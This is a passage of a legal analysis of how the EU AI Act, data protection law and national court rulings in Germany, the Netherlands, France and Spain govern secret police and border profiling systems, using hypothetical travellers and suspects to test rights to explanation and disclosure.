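A supplier can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a file for a human assessment. But under Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A supplier of passenger scoring software therefore cannot easily make this argument.

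### Which predictions does the Act ban?

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Such a system is classed as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the ban as high, because all its conditions must be met at once.

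Luca's place on the list of people likely to become violent is a borderline case. The European Commission accepts a system that scores detained young suspects for the risk of reoffending, because verifiable facts already link them to a crime. The police would argue that Luca's arrest links him to a crime in the same way. He could answer that an arrest shows only suspicion, especially if the prosecutor dropped the case, and that the police are using it to predict something other than what he was arrested for. He has the better argument if the arrest led to nothing further.

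Nora could also try to rely on the ban. Her cash payment is a verifiable fact, but it has no direct link to a crime, and her reviewer had no other evidence when the flag arrived. The exception covers AI that supports an assessment that "already" has a factual basis, so a review that starts from the flag should not qualify. The government might reply that a courier in the air is already committing a crime, so the model detects an offence rather than predicting one. The Commission generally treats traveller scores as high-risk and warns only that some may fall under the ban. No decision on this point is known.

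Both of them would need to know what data the model used, and Article 5 gives them no right to find out.

### What the police learn from their supplier

Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must also help the police to interpret its output. A force that receives such instructions should therefore be able to explain to a judge what a score of 0.83 means.

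The technical documentation under Article 11 goes much further. It covers the general logic, the main design choices, the training data and the test results, and the supplier must keep it for ten years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows smaller suppliers to provide it in a simplified form. But the documentation is meant for authorities, so a police force that wants it for a future lawsuit should ask for it in its purchase contract.

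High-risk systems must also log events automatically. The police must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For passenger data, the PNR Directive's five-year period is more useful. But Luca may have less time than that. If he learns of the list after a year, the police may already have deleted the logs of his score without breaching the Act.

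Before first using a high-risk system, the police must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including arrangements for complaints. Since the July amendments, the police may refer to or copy in parts of their data protection impact assessment.

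This assessment could have exposed the problem with Nora's flag in advance, because a unit that considered who pays cash might have noticed the effect on an ethnic minority. The police must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require them to publish anything or show the assessment to Nora.

### What can the authorities demand?

For police and border systems, Article 74(8) requires Member States to choose as supervisor either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority that checks Nora's data may therefore also supervise the model under the AI Act.

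Under Article 74, the authority gets full access to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The supplier cannot refuse access on grounds of trade secrecy.

Article 78 limits what the authority may pass on by requiring it to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. If a police force built the system itself, the technical documentation stays on police premises. The authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. An authority that has few technical experts, and none with clearance, may be unable to use this right.

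The Act also makes exceptions for "sensitive operational data", meaning police data whose disclosure could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings. Such data is excluded from the duty to report risks and serious incidents and from the exchange of information between authorities under Article 78. A police force might try to classify its whole record of past flags as sensitive operational data.

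A data protection authority should rely on both the AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive when it writes to the police. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, provides that the Act "shall not affect" the Directive. The authority therefore keeps its power under the Directive to demand all the information it needs, even where an exception in the AI Act applies.

Article 77 gives other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documents. In July, the European Parliament and Council changed the procedure so that these bodies must now request the documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide them without undue delay, obtaining them from the supplier or the police where necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the police directly.

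If the documents are not enough to establish whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This may be the most useful power in the Act for someone like Nora.

A new Article 4a may help with the missing figures on ethnic origin. It allows suppliers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to detect bias, where strictly necessary and under tight conditions. But it does not oblige the police to look for bias or expressly lift the PNR Directive's ban on processing booking data that reveal ethnic origin. A unit would be safer testing its model on artificial bookings, and Article 4a requires it to try other data first anyway.

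Nora can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on her own case. By contrast, if she complains under the Law Enforcement Directive, the supervisory authority must tell her the outcome.

### A register that the public cannot read

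Anyone will be able to look up many high-risk systems outside policing in an EU database and learn what each system is for, what data it uses and roughly how it works. Article 49(4) puts police, migration and border systems in a secure section of the database, which only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities responsible for these systems may open (European Commission, *Article 49*).

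Even that section leaves out useful information. *Annex II*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, marks the missing fields. The supplier must register the system's name and purpose, but not the description of its data and "operating logic". The police register their name and a link to the supplier's entry, but not a summary of their impact assessments. The authority can obtain all of this, but not by searching the register.

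The Act hides all of these entries, but the reasons for secrecy do not justify hiding every field. A criminal who reads that a unit uses software called X to assess passengers does not learn which bookings X selects. The public could learn from the same entry that the system exists, and a lawyer would know what to ask for. A police force might object that a product's name leads to the supplier's brochures and perhaps to known weaknesses, which may justify hiding some entries.

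The register gives the police a reason to check their supplier. If they find that a system they intend to use is not registered, they must not use it, but Nora cannot check whether they obeyed.

### What must the police tell people in advance?

Article 26(11) requires users of the systems in Annex III to inform people if a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to tell the applicants that it does.

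For law enforcement, the same paragraph refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which permits a very general public notice and lets Member States restrict the information given to individuals, so the AI Act adds nothing for Nora at this stage. Daniel should be told more. An office deciding whether he may travel is normally controlling migration, so the ordinary duty to inform him should apply if an AI system helps with the decision.

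### Article 86, clause by clause

Suppose the duties already apply and a learned model gave Nora her score of 0.83. The European Commission's *Article 86* page reproduces Article 86(1), which is one long sentence in which each part matters.

The right covers every high-risk system in Annex III except those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. It therefore covers police and border systems, even though the Act often makes exceptions for them elsewhere.

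The decision must be one "taken by the deployer". This is a problem for Nora because the unit uses the model, but the border police decided to search her and may never have used it. If both belong to the same police force, one can treat the force as the deployer. If not, she should argue that the unit took its own decision when it passed on her name. *SCHUFA* supports this argument, because the Court of Justice refused there to let an organisation that calculates scores avoid responsibility by pointing to the one that acts on them.

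Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output". Unlike Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, it does not require a decision based solely on automated processing, so the human review does not defeat Nora's claim. Recital 171 is narrower than the article and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Nora would meet even that test because her reviewer found nothing apart from the flag, but a passenger who was also on a wanted list might not.

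The decision must have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her point of view is therefore part of the test for harm, but not for significance. As under Article 11 of the Directive, Nora's search should be significant enough, but Tomas's short stop probably would not be, even if a high-risk system had selected him.

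She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This does not entitle her to the system's weights or source code. But "main elements" must mean more than the fact that a computer flagged her, since the explanation of the system's role already covers that. Recital 171 supports this reading, because under it the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

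An adequate explanation might read:

> An AI system compared your booking with those of earlier passengers and gave it a high score. A member of staff reviewed the result and asked border officers to question you. Your method of payment and type of ticket contributed most to the score.

### How much survives the exceptions?

Under Article 86(2), the right to an explanation does not apply to the use of AI systems for which exceptions or restrictions "follow from" EU law or from national law that complies with EU law. The police will point to the national rules that let them restrict access to data under the Law Enforcement Directive, and argue that it would be strange if the right to an explanation let people avoid those rules.

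Nora can answer that the exception must concern "the obligation under that paragraph", which is the duty to explain. A law on access to personal data passed before the AI Act does not mention that duty. A court could still accept the police's argument, because the words "follow from" are loose, but it should then also apply the Directive's test of necessity and proportionality.

On that basis, the first two sentences of the explanation should usually stay in. Nora already knows that officers searched her, and telling her that an AI system and a reviewer were involved reveals little about the criteria. The police have a better case for withholding the last sentence, or for reducing it to "details of your booking". If they have secretly followed someone from the airport, they can probably withhold the whole explanation until the investigation is over.

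A Member State could also pass a law that exempts all police systems from Article 86. The article refers to "AI systems for which" exceptions exist, which seems to allow exceptions for whole systems. But the national law must comply with EU law, including the Charter, and a total exemption would deny an explanation even to people who could not use it to evade the police. Nora would have good arguments against such an exemption, although she might need to take them to the Court of Justice.

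Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR when a bank's decision is fully automated. It can add more to the Law Enforcement Directive, which contains no right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision. For passenger data, the government might argue that paragraph 210 of the 2022 judgment already gives Nora what she needs, but she would still be entitled to whatever Article 86 adds.

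Luca may gain more from Article 86 than Nora does, since no court has laid down rules for lists like his. He can ask for an explanation only if he knows about the list. If his force must then explain the role of the score and the main elements of its decision to visit him, he could find out that an arrest that led nowhere still counts against him.

### What if the system also serves national security?

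Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whatever the type of body, so it could cover a police counter-terrorism unit as well as an intelligence service.

The word "exclusively" limits the Act's national security exemption. Under recital 24, a system supplied for both national security and law enforcement falls within the Act, and its supplier must comply. If a machine-learning model scored the guests in the hotel register that police and an intelligence service share, the intelligence service could use it for espionage cases without being bound by the Act, but the police would be bound when using it to look for drug couriers.

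The recital also applies when an intelligence service lends the police, even temporarily, a system made only for national security. The police must make sure that the system complies with the Act before they use it for law enforcement. They may be unable to do so if the service refuses to show them the documentation. Using the system would then be unlawful, but an outsider would have difficulty discovering that the police had used it.

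### When do the rules begin to apply?

Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision or system | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain crime predictions, Article 5(1)(d) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Main high-risk duties for new police and border systems | 2 December 2027 |
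| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in service | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI components of the large EU databases put into service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Nora would probably still fail if she invoked it now, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the Act until the design changes significantly after the starting date, although the bans apply regardless and public authorities have a final deadline.

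This transitional rule covers all copies of a program that share the same design, as long as one copy is lawfully in service before 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39. Software that police already use, including the analysis programs that German courts have examined, could therefore remain outside most of the Act until August 2030. A major redesign would end that exemption earlier, but it is unclear from the recital whether retraining a model on new data counts as a major redesign.

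The later date for large databases applies to systems such as the Schengen Information System and ETIAS. The EU has postponed ETIAS indefinitely, and any of its AI components that enter service after 2 August 2027 would miss the cut-off for the extra time.

### Does the Act preserve secrecy?

In *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), which examined the draft AI Act, Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada argued that secrecy around AI results from legal and commercial choices as well as complicated technology. In their view, a law leaves those choices in place if it sends information mainly to suppliers, users and regulators.

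The final Act addresses part of this criticism of the Commission's 2021 draft by adding a right to an explanation and a fundamental rights impact assessment. But the draft would have put police systems in the public database, so the final register gives the public less information about policing than the draft would have.

A defender of the Act could reply that a confidential system can still be supervised. An independent authority can read the documentation and inspect the training data and, if necessary, the code, without revealing to traffickers which bookings to avoid. An expert will also find faults that Nora would miss even if she had the whole file.

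This reply is convincing about supervision where the authority has the staff and equipment for it, but many authorities do not. It is less convincing about Nora's own remedy, because the Court of Justice does not consider it enough for a judge to see a secret file, and it would be odd if it were enough for a regulator to see it.

### Would the Council of Europe's AI convention help?

The Council of Europe, the organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed it that day. Article 14 requires the parties to provide accessible and effective remedies when the use of AI violates human rights. Information about systems that could significantly affect those rights must go to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information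 should be enough for those people to contest the decision.

That comes close to what Nora needs, and it addresses the content of the information more directly than Article 86 does. But the phrase "where appropriate" gives governments discretion to withhold that information, and they do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect national security. The Convention also does not create its own court.

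The Convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. None had ratified it by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether enough have since. If the EU becomes bound by the Convention, Nora's lawyer could ask the Court of Justice to interpret "main elements" in Article 86 as the information needed to contest the search.

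## How have national courts treated undisclosed systems?

Most of the AI Act does not yet bind the police, so a judge who heard Nora's case today would have to look elsewhere for guidance. Apart from the Belgian lawsuits over passenger data and indirect access, courts in at least four Member States have dealt with automated systems that the people affected could not inspect. Most of these systems had nothing to do with policing, and the courts applied different laws:

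| Ruling | System | Policing? | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Any algorithm that decides administrative cases alone | Not specifically | French constitution | A secret algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision |
| Netherlands, 2020 | SyRI, which looked for welfare and tax fraud | No | European Convention on Human Rights | The rules on SyRI had no binding effect |
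| Germany, 2023 | Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg | Yes | German constitution | Part of each law was unconstitutional |
| France, 2025 | Video analysis in the town of Moirans | Yes | French data protection law | The town used it unlawfully |
| Spain, 2025 | BOSCO, which checks claims to an electricity discount | No | Spanish transparency law and constitution | The government must release the source code |

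### Germany: searching all the police files at once

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program made by the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The program pooled records from several police systems so officers could search them together and find connections between people, places and events. Hesse passed a law authorising its use in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that law in 2019 but had not used its new powers when two groups of people challenged both laws in the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).

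On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) decided two cases under the Basic Law, the country's constitution, which gives people a right to "informational self-determination", or control over their own data. It cited the EU ruling on passenger data only in support (*Automated data analysis*, 2023, English text of the judgment, 1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20).

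Hesse's police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. In 12,000 of those cases, the police were taking precautions against future crimes, and the law did not require a specific danger for this use.

The pool also contained many people nobody suspected of anything. If Luca had once witnessed a traffic accident in Hesse, his name would be in the case management system, which fed the platform automatically. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in those files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had recorded something about each person.

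### How the German judges measured the intrusion

The police already held these records lawfully, but the judges treated the analysis as a separate interference with people's rights. They reasoned that linking records can produce new knowledge about a person and come close to building a full profile.

How serious the interference is depends mainly on the data and the method. Looking up a name in a few police files is a minor interference. Searching a large pool of data for statistical peculiarities, without a suspect or a known fact to start from, is much more serious. So is letting software assess how dangerous a particular person is, which is how Luca got onto the list of people likely to become violent. The judges also consider a measure more serious if the person does not notice it or can hardly go to court over it.

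To justify a serious interference, the police must have specific facts that point to a certain kind of incident within a foreseeable time, and to particular people who will be involved. General experience is not enough. The incident must also threaten something especially important, such as a person's life or the security of the state.

If legislators want the police to analyse data before a danger exists, they must make the analysis less intrusive by limiting the data and methods in the law itself. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits. The judges declared Hamburg's provision on precautionary analysis void and let Hesse use its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions, including that officers explain in writing each time why the requirements were met. Both states kept the power to analyse data to avert an existing danger.

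### Self-learning systems under the Basic Law

The Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems for comparing passengers with criteria. The German judges allow police to use such systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the difficulty of checking them, but a law that permits analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude them. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation", mainly to signal that they did not mean self-learning software, but the judges did not consider this explicit enough.

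The judges also worried about programs that never change. A fixed program with many matching steps can be largely impossible to follow, both for the officer who uses it and for the person it picks out. They wrote that neither individual legal protection nor administrative oversight can work without a way to find and correct the program's errors. Having people set the criteria in advance is therefore not enough to make a system safe. Nora's rule has a handful of conditions, but a program could apply ten thousand fixed conditions and be no easier to explain to her than a learned model.

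The judges also saw a risk that, if the software came from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders could manipulate or read the data unnoticed.

### What the German judges did not decide

The complainants also argued that the two laws violated the right to effective legal protection in Article 19(4) of the Basic Law. The judges refused to examine this argument because the complainants had not sufficiently shown how the laws might violate that right. So the most important national judgment on police data analysis does not settle what a person must be told after an analysis has singled them out.

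It does require rules on transparency, legal protection and oversight in all cases. Data protection officers inside and outside the police can share the checking and may use random samples, but they can only check an analysis if the reasons for it are written down. The state may need to monitor how more complex software performs over time.

The judges were most specific about publication. When legislators leave it to the police to work out the limits on data and methods, the police must write down the criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. Publication is meant to compensate for the lack of court challenges. People usually do not know that the police analysed their data, so they do not sue, and administrative courts never get the chance to clarify a vague law.

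This could give Nora's lawyer something to read before a lawsuit, but it would probably cover which files and kinds of search are allowed, rather than a particular profile of drug couriers. The duty also applies only to analysis that begins before there is an identifiable danger. The judges left open whether legislators who choose the stricter threshold must set similar limits.

### New complaints against the German states

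Hesse then rewrote its law. In June 2024, Singelnstein challenged the new version before the Constitutional Court on behalf of six people (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2024). The case, 1 BvR 1557/24, was still pending in spring 2026, and no judgment is known as of December 2026.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that had sent an expert to the first hearing, gave the court its opinion in March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) has one chapter on whether anybody can test and audit the system, and others on vague legal wording and avoidable dependence on suppliers. The judges can therefore use it to address the issue they avoided in 2023, if they find this complaint detailed enough.

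Two related cases could also produce rulings. In May 2025, the Green group in Hesse's parliament challenged several police powers, including data analysis, in the state's constitutional court (Kalscheuer and Harding, 2025, *Normenkontrollantrag*). Two months later, Moini (2025, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*) asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review Bavaria's law on behalf of eight complainants.

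### The German government's plans for federal police

Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) now wants to give similar powers to the country's two main federal forces, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, which guards borders and airports. Its April 2026 package includes the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), which it sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 1 May.

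Under this bill, the Federal Criminal Police Office could analyse data to investigate a serious crime on the list of offences for which German police may tap telephones. It could also do so if specific facts suggest that someone will soon commit such a crime against interests such as a person's life or the security of the state. The Federal Police would get its own list, which includes people-smuggling that endangers lives. The government chose the strict threshold from the 2023 judgment and argues that the bill meets the judges' requirements.

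The safeguards are thinner once an analysis begins:

- Notification. The provisions on data analysis do not require the police to tell anyone, even afterwards, and the rest of the bill adds no such duty for them.
- Logging. The police must log each access and each processing step, and also the "target person", so that the data protection authority can check them. That should help if officers were looking for Nora herself. If she only turned up as a contact of somebody else, the authority may find it harder to trace the analysis to her.
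- Approval. Senior officials order the analysis, and at the Federal Criminal Police Office any staff member qualified to be a judge may do so. No court is involved.
- Human decisions. The police may not base a decision with serious consequences for someone solely on the analysis. The government refers here to Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive.
- Later review. The bill has no expiry date and requires no evaluation.

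The bill also requires the police to prevent discriminatory algorithms from developing or being used. It does not ban self-learning systems, and it lets both forces train them on real personal data. That may be compatible with the 2023 judgment, because the judges demanded an express ban only below the strict threshold. But they wanted special procedural safeguards for any self-learning system in police work, and a general instruction not to discriminate does not specify how anyone would detect discrimination by a system.

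The government relies partly on other laws for those details. The federal data protection commissioner must be consulted before the software goes into service and can order the police to fix serious violations. The government also lists duties under the AI Act on risk management, biased training data, transparency and human oversight. These all fall under the postponed high-risk rules, so they would not yet apply if the German police began using the software in early 2027. The bill's budget provides for 84 new posts to run the analysis in the two forces, but none for the commissioner who must supervise it.

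### What the government and its critics argue

The government's main argument is the volume of data. Officers who investigate terrorism or organised crime must find links between people, places and offences in records that grow every year, and after an attack they need results quickly. All the data would come from files the police are already allowed to use. The software could not connect directly to social media or registers outside law enforcement, although officers could add data from them in a particular case.

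On review, the government also argues that parliament, superiors, reporting duties and the courts already control the police continuously. Its appeal to the courts is weak, because the bill does not require anyone to tell people that the police analysed their data.

Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal protection unanswered. The text of the main bill supports this objection at least on legal protection. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the low thresholds and the lack of a court order in the parallel bill on criminal procedure, and warns that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns count as suspicious.

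The 2023 judgment did not require a court order for data analysis, so the critics cannot simply quote it. They can instead point to an inconsistency, since the main bill does require a court order when the police want a body outside the EU to compare someone's face with pictures on the internet.

Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that it is unconstitutional for the police to permanently merge data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, without storage limits, before anyone has run a search. The government replies that merging the files separately for each case would take too long, and that existing rules on access and on reviewing stored data continue to apply. In 2023, the Constitutional Court treated automatic merging as making an analysis more intrusive, but set no fixed limit on which files the police may merge. Botta's argument may therefore succeed,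 but the court would have to go further than it did in that ruling.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the options the judges gave them, above all the choice of which files to include. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, is more cautious and thinks many constitutional limits in this area are still unclear.

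More than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the surveillance package by its first reading in July (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). At a Bundestag committee hearing on 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection (Bundestag, 2026, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*). *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) focuses on the experts who considered the bills unconstitutional.

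The bills do not appear to have passed. *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a Bundestag notice of 20 October, still describes the powers as "planned", and no later vote is known. The Bundestag did pass a new Federal Police Act on 25 September (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), but that is a separate law, to which the main bill would add the data analysis powers.

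### SyRI: the State would not show its model

The Dutch judgment on SyRI came three years before the German one, and secrecy mattered much more to its result. Authorities looking for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud could ask for a SyRI project in a neighbourhood. An agency then linked government files on the residents, such as those on work, benefits, debts and housing, and ran them through a risk model. If the model flagged an address or a person, analysts at the social affairs inspectorate reviewed the case and could submit a risk report. Nobody told residents about a report on them unless they asked.

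Civil society organisations sued the Dutch State over SyRI. They suspected that the system used data mining and self-learning methods to profile poor neighbourhoods. The State replied that the system only compared facts and used a simple decision tree. The State refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that it could not tell whether the State or the claimants were right about how the system worked, because the State had not given the judges information they could use to check its description. They therefore looked at what the legislation permitted and found that the law left room for more advanced methods than the State had described.

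The judges then applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and used the principles of EU data protection law to interpret it. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that SyRI's rules were not transparent and verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives. A resident could not find out how the model had assessed her, and no independent body checked before each project whether it was proportionate. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poor people and migrants, and the judges could not establish whether anything in the model countered that risk.

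The State's refusal to disclose therefore damaged its case, although it did not prove that the model discriminated. The claimants did not have to show that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. The State had to show that its safeguards worked, because it wanted to interfere with people's private lives, and it had withheld the information it needed to do this. *Kadi II* leads to a similar result for an individual sanction, but the Dutch judges applied the idea to a whole system and declared the rules behind it non-binding.

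Nora's lawyer could use the same approach against a police model, because Article 8 of the Convention also binds the police. But the police would have a stronger case for secrecy than a welfare inspectorate. They could also avoid the State's mistake by showing the model to a judge in a closed procedure or having an independent expert test it. The judgment carries limited authority, since it comes from a court of first instance and the State did not appeal.

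### France: an algorithm that must stay secret may not decide alone

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council held that it was constitutional to let the administration take some decisions about individuals solely on the basis of an algorithm. A group of senators had challenged the data protection law that allowed this before it came into force. The Council based its ruling partly on the safeguards in the law.

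One safeguard is that the administration must mention the algorithm in the decision and, if the person asks, explain the main features of how it works. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose the algorithm's operating principles without harming a legally protected secret or interest. The protected interests include public security and the detection and prevention of crime.

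The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it worked in their case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the changes. The Court of Justice used much the same argument about passenger data four years later.

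Disputes are usually about how much the police must disclose. Under the French rule, the police may keep a system secret, but then they may not let the computer decide. This seems to give strong protection to someone stopped by the police, which we can test by applying the rule to the three people in the earlier examples.

Nora would gain little because a member of staff reviewed her match. She would have the same difficulty as under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, and the unit could keep its system secret.

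Tomas is in the opposite position. Suppose his patrol had orders to stop every car on the screen. The computer alone would then have chosen him, but its operating principle is not secret, since anyone may know that the system compares number plates with a list of stolen cars. The French rule therefore would not forbid the stop either.

The Council's ruling would help Luca most if software alone put him on the list and the police refused to reveal how. The police could still deny that a place on an internal list is an "individual administrative decision", because the Council had in mind formal decisions that a person receives in writing, such as a refusal of a benefit. When officers stop someone in the street, they issue no document that could mention an algorithm.

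France has a separate, stricter provision on automated decisions for police data. It prohibits decisions with legal or significant effects if they rest solely on automated processing meant to predict or assess a person's characteristics, whether or not the method is secret. The Council's rule therefore adds little to the limits on French police, though it remains a good argument in countries that allow automated police decisions.

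A later French ruling did concern a policing tool. On 24 January 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Administrative Court of Grenoble held that the town of Moirans had used the video analysis software Briefcam unlawfully. Such software can search recordings for people by their appearance, such as the colour of their clothes. The court applied data protection law and objected to the use of the software itself. Someone in Nora's position could use the ruling to challenge a system that lacks a proper legal basis, but it does not establish what the police must reveal about a lawful one.

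### BOSCO: when does publishing source code endanger security?

Spain's Supreme Court has gone furthest on disclosure. The Spanish government developed BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparent government, concluded that the program was rejecting some eligible people, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed, citing intellectual property and security.

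On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code of BOSCO. It applied the country's transparency law together with the constitutional right of access to public records, and stressed that people need to be able to check programs that determine their rights. Intellectual property was a weak objection because the administration itself had made BOSCO for a public task.

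The security objection was more serious. BOSCO uses sensitive personal information, and the government feared that attackers would study the code for weaknesses. The judges weighed that risk against the public interest in access and did not accept that it automatically justified refusal. They reasoned that openness can also improve security, because developers take more care when others will read their code, and outsiders can find and report flaws.

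Nora could not simply demand the same from the police. The conditions for the discount are already public in Spanish regulations, so the code only shows whether the program applies them correctly, whereas the criterion in Nora's case is itself secret. The Spanish transparency law also lists the prevention and investigation of crime as a separate ground for refusing access, which the government had no reason to use for an electricity discount. If a company such as Palantir owns the program, the intellectual property argument becomes stronger.

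The BOSCO judgment is still useful to Nora because the police may have two separate fears about disclosure, that someone will break into the system or that someone will learn how to avoid being flagged. BOSCO deals only with break-ins, and after that ruling a Spanish authority should have to explain why releasing its particular code would be dangerous. In a system with fixed rules, programmers can keep the rules in a separate file, so a police unit could publish the matching program and withhold that file. An expert could then test whether the program compares bookings correctly, but Nora would still not know that she had been flagged for paying cash.

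## Can a system be explained without helping people evade it?

The police have one main reason to keep a criterion from Nora: if smugglers learn that the unit looks for cash payments, they will pay by card. The Dutch State withheld the SyRI model for the same kind of reason, and for some criteria the argument is probably right. But it rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

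1. Disclosure would teach offenders something useful that they do not already know.
2. They can change the features that count against them.
3. Changing those features costs them little, and they can still commit the crime.
4. The loss in detections outweighs the gain in accuracy and redress.

### When can offenders use what they learn?

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) concluded that people can game an algorithm in fewer situations than governments and companies claim. Gaming means changing one's behaviour to get a better result without changing what the algorithm is trying to measure. A smuggler who switches to a card is gaming, but Luca is not if he stays out of trouble to get off the list of people likely to become violent, because he has done what the police want.

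Offenders can often guess a criterion. An experienced smuggler probably already suspects that cash attracts attention. A smuggling ring could also send ten people through the airport and compare the bookings of those whom officers stop. Secrecy is more useful when offenders would not expect the criterion. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a gang's meeting place, which is a good sign of drug trafficking until the gang learns that the police are watching it and meets elsewhere.

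A courier can easily change how she pays for a ticket, but she cannot undo the short trips she made this year. A smuggling ring, however, can replace her with someone who has never flown the route. It can also wait, because the unit is normally allowed to keep booking data for only six months. Luca cannot undo an arrest or wait for it to be deleted, and nobody can take his place on the list, so the risk of evasion is a weak reason for the police to hide that arrests count.

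Changing behaviour to evade an algorithm can have drawbacks even when the change is easy. Cofone and Strandburg discuss a case close to Nora's, in which an algorithm looks for plane tickets bought with cash at the last minute. A trafficker could book two weeks earlier with a credit card, but cash leaves fewer traces, and drug deals may be arranged less than two weeks ahead. If so, the algorithm will still flag many traffickers who know the criterion, and those who switch to cards will leave evidence for a later investigation.

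Complexity also makes a system harder to game, because someone may have to change several features together to alter the result. Simple rules are easier to explain, but they can also be easy to evade. Nora's rule flags a booking only if it meets every condition, so a smuggler who learns one of them can escape by breaking it.

Policing is still a harder case than most because smugglers try to avoid the unit's assessment, unlike loan applicants, who submit to the lender's assessment. A smuggling ring could also send many innocent travellers who fit the profile to keep officers busy while the real courier gets through. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge these tactics but do not measure how offenders react to real disclosures. Their analysis supports making the police justify secrecy for each criterion, but it does not establish that police criteria are safe to publish.

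They also warn that authorities may exaggerate the risk of evasion. Weak criteria are the easiest to evade and the most embarrassing to reveal, so an authority may prefer keeping them secret to finding better ones.

### Does secrecy keep a system accurate?

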